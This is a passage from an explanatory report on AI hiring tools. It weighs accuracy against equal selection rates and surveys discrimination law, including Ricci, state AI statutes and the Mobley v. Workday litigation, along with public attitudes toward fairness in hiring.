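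### Whether to give up any accuracy at all

Some psychologists object to the idea of a trade. Potosky, Bobko and Roth (2008) say in *Some comments on pareto thinking, test validity, and adverse impact* that employers who use the Pareto method essentially give up some validity to "hopefully achieve some reduction" in adverse impact. The three researchers had concluded in 2005 that adding other methods to an ability test usually reduces adverse impact only modestly.

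Potosky and colleagues were commenting on *Validity and adverse impact potential of predictor composite formation* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2008), which used the 2005 data to argue that the reduction could be much larger. The paper assumed that the employer hires 10% of applicants. The ability test alone had a validity of 0.51 and an impact ratio of 0.23. Adding an interview and using the most accurate weights, as Potosky and colleagues did, raised these to 0.61 and 0.27. Weighting the test at 0.2 and the interview at 0.8 instead gave a validity of 0.55 and an impact ratio of 0.43.

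Whether the last option requires a sacrifice depends on what the employer uses now. It is more accurate than the test alone and produces more equal outcomes. But it has 10% less validity than the most accurate combination, so Potosky and colleagues are right that an employer already using that combination would be making a sacrifice.

De Corte and colleagues reply that employers make such sacrifices all the time. They shorten tests to save money, sort scores into pass and fail, and use equal weights because they are easy to administer. Nobody requires them to maximise validity, and doing so amounts to giving the impact ratio no importance. This doesn't show that diversity is worth the cost, since an employer could reasonably accept less accuracy to save money and refuse it for anything else. It does show that the most accurate weights reflect a choice about values as much as any others do.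 (The method applies the same weights and pass mark to everyone, but Rupp and colleagues treat its legality as a question of its own.)

De Corte and colleagues calculated what happens when an employer hires 20% of 500 applicants, about 12% of whom belong to the minority. Using the ability test alone, the employer would expect to hire four minority applicants. Accepting 10% less validity than the best combination offers would raise this to six. That is a 60% increase before rounding, but chance could easily hide a difference of two people.

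Relying less on the ability test can also change what kind of person gets hired, and De Corte and colleagues warn that the new hires may be slower to learn or solve problems. Moving from the most accurate combination to a slightly less accurate one has a smaller effect, because all of their combinations with at least 90% of the maximum validity produced scores that correlated at 0.85 or more with those from the most accurate one.

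### Weights that work less well on new applicants

If an employer calculates its weights from a small validation study, the weights will partly reflect chance. Suppose the Black employees in a study of 100 people happen to do unusually well on a personality questionnaire. The Pareto method will give the questionnaire a large weight and forecast a high impact ratio. The actual ratio will be lower than the forecast because next year's applicants won't have the same luck.

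Song, Wee and Newman (2017), in *Diversity shrinkage*, measured this effect by simulation. They calculated Pareto-optimal weights from samples of different sizes and tested them on new data. For combinations of cognitive tests with other measures, such as personality questionnaires, the diversity gains shrank considerably when the original sample had 500 people or fewer. For combinations of different cognitive tests, the shrinkage was usually negligible with as few as 100 people. Shrinkage was larger where the original calculation had predicted a bigger improvement, so larger predicted gains call for more caution.

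With samples of at least 100, the weights still typically did better on new data than equal weights. But many validation studies are smaller than that. An employer with a sample that small would probably do better to start from published estimates, even though these may not fit its jobs exactly.

In 2023, Song and other researchers published a formula that estimates the shrinkage in advance. The free code in *Pareto-Optimal Shrinkage Formula* applies it using the size of the original sample, the weights, and the correlations of the selection methods with performance and race. An employer could use it to correct the whole curve before choosing a point, rather than choose a ratio of 0.8 and discover a year later that it was really 0.6.

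### Recruiting different applicants

All these calculations assume a fixed pool of applicants. An employer can also try to change who applies, which is the only approach that could improve both diversity and performance without a better selection method.

Attracting more minority applicants does little by itself to raise the impact ratio. Suppose an employer passes 160 of 800 White applicants (20%) and 20 of 200 Black applicants (10%), a ratio of 0.50. If it attracts another 200 Black applicants much like the first 200 and keeps the same pass mark, it will pass 40 Black applicants instead of 20. That is an improvement, but the ratio will still be 0.50. If only 5% of the new applicants pass, the employer will pass 30 Black applicants and its ratio will fall to about 0.38, so it would look worse if judged only by its ratio, even though it passed more Black applicants than before.

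Employers can use targeted recruiting to attract people who are likely to do well. When the test and interview are weighted 1 to 3, the gap is 0.44 standard deviations and the ratio is 0.50. If outreach raised the average score of Black applicants by 0.2 standard deviations, the ratio would rise to 0.70 without the employer changing its weights or losing validity.

*Recruitment Efforts to Reduce Adverse Impact* (2009), by Newman and Lyon, uses a mathematical model to compare recruiting strategies. The best strategy was to recruit for cognitive ability among all applicants and for conscientiousness within the underrepresented group. With realistic assumptions about how much recruiting can change who applies, this strategy greatly increased both the average performance of hires and the share who came from that group. As a first guide to recruiting this way, Newman and Lyon also studied which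 features of an employer's image attract people with particular abilities and personalities.

Much of this evidence comes from a model, so the size of the benefit in practice is uncertain. A company may advertise for conscientious people and attract people who only think they are conscientious. Employers may also compete for the same strong minority candidates, so that one company's ratio improves while another's gets worse. Recruiting does more good when it reaches people who would not otherwise have applied for this kind of work, for example because they never saw the advertisement or assumed they had no chance.

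## Establish what the law permits and requires

US employers must follow two rules that can conflict. They may not treat an applicant differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, which is disparate treatment. They also may not use a neutral method that disadvantages a group without sufficient job-related justification, which is disparate impact. An employer that ignores a large gap in selection rates risks a disparate impact claim, but closing the gap by considering each applicant's race risks a disparate treatment claim.

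Both rules come from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Separate laws protect people aged 40 or over and people with disabilities. None of these laws sets a figure for how much accuracy an employer should give up to make outcomes more equal.

### Disparate impact and its three steps

The Supreme Court established disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, had kept Black employees in its lowest-paid department. It already required a high school diploma for jobs in its better departments, and on the day Title VII took effect, it began to require new employees who wanted those jobs to pass two aptitude tests as well. In North Carolina, 34% of White men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of White people and 6% of Black people had passed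 a set of tests that included the same two. White employees who had never met these requirements were doing well in the better jobs. The Court ruled unanimously that an employer can't use such requirements unless they relate to performance on the job, even if it doesn't intend to discriminate.

In 1978, federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule and describe how to validate a test that has adverse impact. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII itself in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, after a 1989 Supreme Court decision had made such cases harder to win. A case now has three steps:

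1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. If nobody can separate the parts of the decision process, the applicant may challenge the process as a whole.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer manages this, the applicant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's needs with less impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

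The law comes closest to setting how much validity an employer must give up for equality when it requires a comparison with alternative hiring methods. Under the Guidelines, employers should choose the method with less adverse impact when two are "substantially equally valid". The Guidelines don't define how large a difference in validity still meets that standard, but the phrase suggests that an employer only has to choose the more equal method if it loses almost no validity by doing so.

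The employer from the previous section combines an ability test with a structured interview. The most accurate weights gave a validity of 0.48 and an impact ratio of 0.40, while weights of 1 to 3 gave a validity of 0.47 and an impact ratio of 0.50. A rejected applicant could reasonably call the two weightings equally valid. Using the interview alone gave a validity of 0.42 and an impact ratio of 0.71, and the employer would have a fair argument that this drop in validity is a real loss. If the employer used only the ability test, an applicant could name the interview as the better alternative, though the employer could reply that interviewing everyone costs too much.

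Title VII doesn't require accuracy for its own sake. An employer that hired by lottery, for example, would probably have no disparate impact to justify. Employers may therefore give up far more accuracy than the law requires, as long as they use permitted means.

The Court also looks at each stage of hiring separately. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of White candidates, but the Court held that this didn't excuse the test, because Title VII protects individuals and some Black candidates had lost their chance at promotion by failing it. An employer therefore can't defend software that screens out one group by hiring more people from that group at a later stage.

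The law treats age differently. An employer can defend a practice that disadvantages older people by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity.

### The ban on adjusting scores, and Ricci

The 1991 act also bans employers from adjusting scores, using different pass marks or otherwise altering the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out the separate pass marks Thorndike had in mind and the simplest way to satisfy Cole's rule. It is uncertain whether a model's score for a résumé counts as the result of an employment test. Even if it does not, giving someone extra points for their race would be disparate treatment.

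Discarding a test is a less obvious way of changing its results, and *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) dealt with a city that did so. New Haven, Connecticut, tested firefighters for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 White candidates passed and 6 of 19 Black candidates did, an impact ratio of 0.54. The city had to fill each vacancy from the top three scorers, so none of the 15 open posts could go to a Black candidate. Fearing a disparate impact lawsuit, the city threw out the results. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, 17 of them White, sued for disparate treatment.

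The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. The majority held that discarding results because of the race of the people who passed is disparate treatment, unless the employer has a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it lose a disparate impact case. A ratio below 0.8 isn't enough, because the employer also needs strong evidence that the test wasn't job-related or that the employer had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

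The exams counted 60% for the written part and 40% for the oral part. One suggested alternative was to weight them 30% and 70%, which would have put three Black candidates in contention for promotion. The majority saw no evidence that the original weights were arbitrary, and thought that changing them at that point could well have broken the ban on altering scores. But it also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

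New Haven, which had already been sued for discarding the results, was then sued for using them. Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter, challenged the disparate impact of the same weights, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2011 that *Ricci* did not block his case.

### Which trades are lawful

The legality of a change seems to depend more on when the employer makes it and whether it treats individuals differently by group than on how much it reduces accuracy. The table shows the likely legal position on race and sex for a private employer.

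| Way of making outcomes more equal | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advertise to more people | Usually lawful | Everyone still faces the same selection |
| Change methods or weights before anyone applies | Probably lawful | *Ricci* allows fair design in advance |
| Treat scores within the margin of error as ties, and break ties without regard to group | Probably lawful | Everyone follows the same rule |
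| Train a model with group data, but hide each applicant's group when it scores them | Unsettled | Scores are blind to group, but the design is not |
| Prefer one group under a voluntary affirmative action plan | Unsettled and risky | Rulings from 1979 and 1987 allow limited plans, but later rulings on race make them vulnerable |
| Discard or reweight results after seeing who passed | Unlawful without strong evidence | *Ricci* |
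| Add points or lower the pass mark for one group | Unlawful | 1991 act |

The Pareto method counts as changing weights in advance, but the employer chooses the weights partly for their effect on racial groups, which an opposing lawyer could call a racial purpose. Rupp and colleagues offer a defence for each point on which someone might challenge the method in court.

Education law offers some support for such a defence. In 2023, a federal appeals court upheld a race-neutral change to admissions at a selective Virginia high school, although opponents said it was meant to change the racial mix. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. But in 2025 the Justice Department warned recipients of federal money that neutral criteria can be unlawful if an organisation picks them as stand-ins for race. An employer is probably safest if it can show that its weights also predict performance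 well and that it fixed them before it saw any applicants.

Whether λ, the penalty on a gap in selection rates, is legal can therefore depend on how a programmer uses it. Software that applies λ to a live pool needs data on each applicant's group and may drop a particular White applicant to improve the ratio, which is very hard to defend. An employer takes much less risk by using the same λ a year earlier to choose weights that apply to everyone. The main version of the exploring model that Li and colleagues tested has a similar problem, because it could give an applicant a bonus based partly on race or gender. The version without that information would be easier to defend.

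### The federal government stops enforcing disparate impact

The federal government used to press employers both to avoid unequal hiring outcomes and to avoid treating applicants differently by traits such as race or sex. Since 2025 it has mostly pressed for the second. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, sets a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and regulations that include such liability. An order from January 2025 had already revoked federal contractors' affirmative action duties.

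The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, removed its guidance on AI and adverse impact from its website in January 2025. In September 2025 it told staff to close, by the end of the month, complaints based only on disparate impact. This was a sharp reversal from April 2024, when the commission argued in a court brief that vendors of AI hiring tools could be liable under discrimination law. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) traces that position to the Workday case described below.

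An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the three steps remain in Title VII, and applicants can still sue once the EEOC has closed their complaints. But a private lawsuit requires an applicant who suspects that software rejected them and can afford to find out. The commission could investigate without waiting for such an applicant.

The retreat also means that an employer worried only about the federal government now has more reason to fear doing too much about a gap in outcomes than doing too little. Someone who proves disparate treatment can win punitive damages, which Title VII does not allow for disparate impact. In June 2025 the Supreme Court also ruled that members of a majority group don't face a higher standard of proof than anyone else. Under state law, doing too little may still be the greater risk.

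### California, Illinois and Connecticut

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules, extended them to automated systems from October 2025. An employer may not use a system that discriminates against a protected group, subject to the usual defences. The regulations don't require bias testing or prescribe a method, but they treat testing as relevant evidence, which gives employers a reason to do it. That evidence includes how good and recent the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it. Employers must also keep the system's data for four years.

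Illinois HB 3773, in force since January 2026, makes it a civil rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on a protected group in recruitment, hiring and other employment decisions. It also bans using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups and requires employers to give notice that they use AI. The statute doesn't specify a ratio or any other threshold for how large a difference in outcomes has to be to count as discrimination. The ban on ZIP codes is much easier to program than the ban on discriminatory effects, but a model can infer where somebody lives from many other kinds of data.

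Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect on 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), which calls the provision the strictest of its kind in any US state. It may change little in practice, because Title VII never exempted decisions made by software, but it should at least discourage employers from blaming a vendor for a model they chose to use.

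### Colorado replaces a duty of care with notices

Colorado's original AI act, SB 24-205, went further than any other state's law in 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026 after objections from industry and Governor Jared Polis, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI sued over the act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department intervened. A federal court paused enforcement on 27 April.

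Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), it repeals the earlier provisions and enacts new requirements.

| | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | "High-risk" AI systems | Technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | None of this kind |
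| Internal process | Risk management programme and annual impact assessments | Developers must give documentation to the companies that use their tools |
| Notice | Before use and after an adverse decision | Before use and after an adverse outcome |
| Right to contest | Correct data, appeal to a person | Correct data, human review |

The biggest loss from the old act is the duty to look for discrimination. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) contrasts the old act's steps to prevent discrimination with the new act's focus on notice. Under the new act, SB 26-189, an employer could send every notice correctly and never calculate an impact ratio. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply to the employer's decisions, but it might learn of a problem only when somebody sued.

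The right to correct data won't fill that gap. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that a person can correct inaccurate data but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant could fix a wrong employment date, but someone whose score fell because of two years spent caring for a parent would have nothing to correct, because the résumé is accurate.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers many employers because it protects job applicants who live in the state and has no exemption for small firms or nonprofits. It also voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a party's own discriminatory use of the technology (Holland & Knight, 2026), so neither a vendor nor an employer can pass all of its liability to the other.

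The attorney general's draft rules of 6 October 2026 presume that software "materially influences" a decision if its output concerns the applicant, the decision-maker reviews the output and the decision agrees with it. The employer can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a person independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects that the presumption treats correlation as causation, because it would apply even when a trained recruiter reached the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds.

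Crenshaw is right about that recruiter. But without some presumption, an applicant would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking, and a company could escape the law by having someone click "approve" 2,404 times. Asking the employer for evidence of a separate review seems fair, because only the employer could have kept any.

The draft would also let applicants see their final score or rank, which the Chamber opposes because people could use scores to work out how a model operates. Disclosure would be useful because an applicant rejected by six employers would have a better idea of what happened if they knew they had scored 0.31 at each.

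The rules were still a draft at the state's hearing on 26 October 2026, and Crenshaw expected the final version only shortly before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit could delay the start, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave the date as 1 January.

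California has separate privacy rules on automated decisions that start the same day. They apply only when software makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, a narrower test than Colorado's. Businesses must explain the system to people and generally offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. In hiring, an employer doesn't have to offer either one if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer with a sound validation study and acceptable selection rates can thus avoid offering a human alternative, and few other rules reward a company so directly for measuring validity.

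### The European Union

The EU AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Companies that supply these systems must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must assign competent people to that oversight, monitor the systems and tell applicants about their use. Rejected applicants can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The act mostly specifies a process. It has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule and doesn't choose between definitions of fairness.

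These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for hiring systems until December 2027 at the latest. In May 2026 EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The agreement doesn't change the law until the Parliament and the Council formally adopt it, so employers should check the EU's Official Journal for the new date.

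European applicants still have legal protection during the delay. EU equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, its version of disparate impact, unless the employer can justify it. Since 2018, data protection law has also given people the right to contest significant decisions made solely by automated means. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that producing a score can count as such a decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily. The ruling resembles Colorado's idea of material influence and makes it harder to avoid the rule by adding a person who always agrees with the score.

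| Law | Starts | What it mainly specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | 1965 | Outcome: no unjustified disparate impact |
| California employment regulations | October 2025 | Outcome, with record-keeping |
| Illinois HB 3773 | January 2026 | Outcome and notice |
| Connecticut SB 5 | October 2026 | Outcome: AI is no defence |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | January 2027 | Notice and a right to contest |
| California privacy rules | January 2027 | Notice and a right to contest, with an exception for some hiring tools |
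| EU AI Act | August 2026 before the agreed delay | Process, notice and a right to an explanation |

Even New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to have impact ratios calculated, sets no minimum ratio. The laws that specify an outcome prohibit unjustified discrimination, and it often takes a lawsuit to determine whether a particular system complied.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important such lawsuit is against Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 and was rejected every time. Some rejections came within hours or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that software had made them. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could act as a proxy for race in a model that isn't given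 race as an input.

Mobley sued Workday, not the employers, in February 2023. In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed the case because he hadn't shown that Workday was an employment agency. He then argued that Workday was the employers' agent, and in July 2024 she accepted this as plausible. According to the law firm Proskauer, she reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. She distinguished this from software that applies an employer's criteria "in a rote way". A vendor could therefore be an agent if its model determines what counts as a good nurse, though perhaps not if its software only rejects applicants without a nursing licence.

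In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's tools had allegedly disadvantaged since September 2020, so that they could join his age claim. Members of this kind of group, called a collective, have to opt in, unlike members of a class action. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) records Workday's objections that it didn't recommend anybody, that employers used its features differently and that applicants' qualifications varied too much. Lin replied that one tool rated applicants' skills as a "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" match for a job, and that whether the system disadvantaged older people was a question common to all the applicants. She was applying a lenient standard for an early stage, and hadn't found that the system disadvantaged older people.

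The plaintiffs also allege that Workday's tools reproduce the make-up of the current workforce because they incorporate pymetrics, whose models were trained on data about employers' existing staff. Workday disputes this and told the court that the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' products.

Workday argued that the age claim should fail because federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue for disparate impact. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, as HR Dive reports, but two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have read the law as Workday does. In July she refused to let the company appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so a higher court may reject the claim after years of litigation.

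On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that the plaintiffs could also sue under California's discrimination law, even if they live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under this law Workday is directly liable for its own conduct as an agent, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove that each employer also broke the law. Lin also allowed a claim that the software penalised signs of illness, such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about bias against Asian Americans and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer, because the plaintiffs didn't have permission to add either.

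The plaintiffs asked the court on 14 September to certify a class action over race, sex, age and disability. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* that they cite a Workday witness who said people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024. The plaintiffs argue that one company's tools put all these people at a disadvantage in the same way.

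Workday filed its answer on 10 November, along with a motion to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. Workday says it made none of the decisions, two different companies built the three challenged features, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and nearly 500 that did not.

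That comparison is less damaging than it sounds. Most applications fail at any employer, so a person could be rejected by most employers of both kinds even if the software made their chances much worse. Comparing selection rates by age, with the features on and off, would be far more informative. The lack of evidence that the software scored particular people is a more serious problem, since someone it never scored can hardly have lost a job because of it.

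The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data needed to settle either question. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Some of Workday's customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for applicant data, but in May 2026 another judge ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over its customers' data because it had no legal right to demand it from them.

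The same ruling let Workday keep its bias tests secret. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege covered the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday kept this protection even though it advertised that it tests for bias. They advise other companies to run their testing through lawyers too. That is sensible for a defendant, but it lets a vendor tell buyers that it tests for bias while withholding the results from rejected applicants. A company that wanted credit for its testing under California's employment regulations would probably have to reveal the results.

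Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age collective, its members would have to pursue their claims individually, and each would need selection data that Workday and many of the employers have been unwilling to provide.

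## Decide who sets the balance and record the reasons

Calculation can rule out a hiring method that is worse than another on both accuracy and equal outcomes, such as giving the ability test and the structured interview equal weight. It can't show whether the most accurate weights, with a validity of 0.48 and an impact ratio of 0.40, are better than the interview alone, with 0.42 and 0.71, so someone has to decide. Under the earlier assumptions, 14 of every 100 Black applicants pass with the interview alone instead of 8, but the employer loses about $1,700 worth of performance per hire per year.

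### Who could decide

| Who | Authority | Knowledge | Likely temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Makes the hire and answers for it in law | Knows the job, but often not how the model works | Protect managers' freedom and discount harm to people it rejects |
| Vendor | Only what customers leave to it | Knows the model, but not each workplace | Pick whatever sells and is easy to defend |
| Legislature | Can bind every employer | Knows little about any one job | Use vague words and leave the hard cases to judges |
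| Court | Can bind the parties to a case | Sees the evidence the parties bring, often years later | Decide on the narrowest available ground |
| Workers and applicants | Complaints and, where there is a union, bargaining | Know the work or the application process, but not the scoring | Prefer rules that help people like themselves |

The employer has the best claim to set the balance in everyday decisions, because it knows the job and pays for bad hires. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, object that employers are legally responsible for algorithms they can't inspect, while vendors see little of how their tools perform for each customer. This makes it hard to trace the source of a bias, but it is less of an obstacle to choosing a balance. An employer can compare two settings if it knows the validity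 and selection rates of each, and it can ask the vendor for those figures before signing a contract.

A bigger worry is that an employer left to decide alone may choose a method that is neither accurate nor equal in its outcomes. *Doing diversity*, an experiment with 512 people in the Netherlands, found that hiring managers favour policies that preserve their autonomy. They prefer unstructured screening and are reluctant to use quotas or standardised or anonymous application forms. If they also prefer unstructured interviews, they will choose a method that predicts job performance less accurately than a structured interview and has a larger Black–White gap. In Kaya and Bogers (2025), *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, staff at a Danish recruitment agency described client companies that did not want women with small children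 or people close to retirement.

A legislature has a better claim to settle a dispute about values, because voters can remove its members. But setting one number for every job would mean treating call centres and airlines alike, and legislators have mostly avoided setting numbers. Colorado's legislature moved from a duty of reasonable care to a duty to give notice, and an employer couldn't use either to decide whether to keep the ability test. A judge might eventually decide whether the employer should have adopted the interview as an alternative, but only if a rejected applicant sued.

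Workers and applicants have the most at stake, but they don't all want the same thing. Current staff may like a method that favours people with their background, and an applicant who is good at reasoning tests will want those tests to count. Both groups are useful judges of whether an interview question is relevant to the work, but they have a weaker claim to set the balance alone because they aren't accountable for the result.

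### When the vendor's default decides

A scoring program needs weights and a cut-off before it can run, so the vendor supplies defaults. An employer that never changes them has accepted the vendor's balance, perhaps without realising there was one. For example, pymetrics used a standard cut-off of 0.5 unless a client asked for something else. Suppose a vendor sells the ability test and interview as a package with equal weights because they look neutral. Every customer that keeps those weights will get an impact ratio of about 0.33 and less accuracy than it could have had.

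Buyers may struggle to find out what balance they have accepted. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* reports an April 2019 review of 18 assessment vendors' public claims, in which some websites had too little information to answer every question about data and fairness. *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms* (2020) argues that software companies use trade secret law to deflect accountability, and proposes mandatory transparency reports. A vendor could keep its code secret and still publish the validity and impact ratio it expects at several settings. It could also require the customer to choose a setting before the software will run.

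The effects of default settings also compound across stages of screening. If two vendors each supply one stage, and each stage has an impact ratio of 0.85, both can say they meet the four-fifths rule. But the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Neither vendor chose that figure, and the employer will see it only if somebody measures from application to offer.

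### What people consider fair in hiring

Public opinion doesn't clearly settle the balance. Quartz's *Americans like diversity at work but only in theory* reports an early 2019 Pew Research Center survey of 6,637 US adults. Three-quarters said it was important for workplaces to promote racial and ethnic diversity. Only 24% said employers choosing between applicants should consider race alongside qualifications to increase diversity, while nearly three-quarters said only qualifications should count, even if that meant less diversity. The headline is a bit unfair, because someone can hold both views and want employers to increase diversity by advertising more widely or dropping a pointless requirement.

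The answers varied by race, with 78% of White Americans saying that only qualifications should count, compared with 54% of Black Americans. Views of "diversity" also differed by party. In YouGov's *Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion* (2026), a survey of 1,091 US adult citizens, 87% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans had a favourable opinion of it.

Wording also changes the result. In the same survey, 65% of all respondents viewed "diversity" favourably, 54% "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion (DEI) programs" and 51% "affirmative action programs". In *Beyond DEI*, Brodbeck, Hannahs and colleagues (2025) asked 3,003 Americans about 21 statements that avoided the words "diversity", "equity" and "inclusion". About eight in ten supported the principles, but only 50% favoured efforts to promote "DEI". Some of that gap may reflect doubts about programs rather than a reaction to the label, since people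 can support a goal but oppose a particular way of reaching it. The effect of question order is easier to isolate. When Gallup varied whether it asked first about affirmative action for women or for minorities, only white men's answers changed.

Experiments about software show a similar pattern. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) described a résumé-scoring algorithm to 598 US residents. Some read that it treated similar candidates alike whatever their group. Others read that, among people with similar qualifications, it favoured either historically marginalised groups or historically privileged ones. A control group read nothing about groups. People of all political views rated the group-neutral version well and the one favouring privileged groups badly. Liberals trusted and supported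 the version favouring marginalised groups more than conservatives did. Reading two paragraphs about discrimination in hiring made no difference to these ratings.

More specific information may have a greater effect. *Equity in employment* (Richter, 2024) describes experiments at the University at Buffalo in which both liberals and conservatives judged merit-based hiring to be less fair after learning about candidates' earlier social and economic advantages or disadvantages. A story about one candidate's unpaid internship is perhaps harder to dismiss than a general statement about injustice, and people can accept it without agreeing on which groups are marginalised.

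People give less consistent answers when researchers show them formal definitions of fairness. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the US for *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*. One scenario asked whether a company hiring for sales jobs should give men and women equal numbers of hires, equal selection rates, equal chances among applicants who would sell well (equal opportunity), or equal chances both among those who would sell well and among those who would not (equalised odds). Across the scenarios, the most common choice was equal numbers in France, equal opportunity in Japan and the US, and equalised odds in China, although Chinese answers varied by scenario.

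These national differences deserve little weight. Only 38% of participants (24% in France) answered at least half of the eight comprehension questions correctly, and the researchers excluded the rest. A second scenario was also about men, women and sales, but involved an award for employees. Only 44% to 55% of people in each country chose the same definition in both scenarios. The published English questionnaire also has the explanation of equal numbers where the explanation of equal selection rates should be, which would have confused anyone who saw it.

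In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) showed 837 US crowdworkers ten applicants and two models' predictions about them, and asked which model was better, without giving them definitions of fairness. From 20 such choices per person, they estimated how much each participant cared about seven measures of accuracy and fairness, and sorted people into five clusters with different priorities. Twenty choices are not many for estimating seven preferences, particularly when the measures overlap. The participants were also 89% White and all had jobs.

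Interviews can show why people's answers change. Kaya, who works for the recruitment agency, and Bogers interviewed 40 job seekers, recruiters, other agency staff and company representatives. When asked what fairness meant, most said only qualifications should matter. The interviewers then described a search for an IT manager in which all the top results were men. Some found the list unfair, while others thought the men were probably better qualified or that the field was simply male-dominated. Several proposed comparing the list with the pool of qualified candidates, so if 20% of the pool were women, about 20% of the list should be too. Only one person fully supported equal quotas.

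None of these studies covered the choice facing the employer in the example, which is whether to keep or drop the ability test. Either option applies the same rule to everyone, so a person who rejects any use of race in hiring could accept both. The surveys are decent evidence that people would object to a bonus for one group, but they provide very little evidence of how much accuracy the public would give up for a higher impact ratio.

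### Four ways to decide despite disagreement

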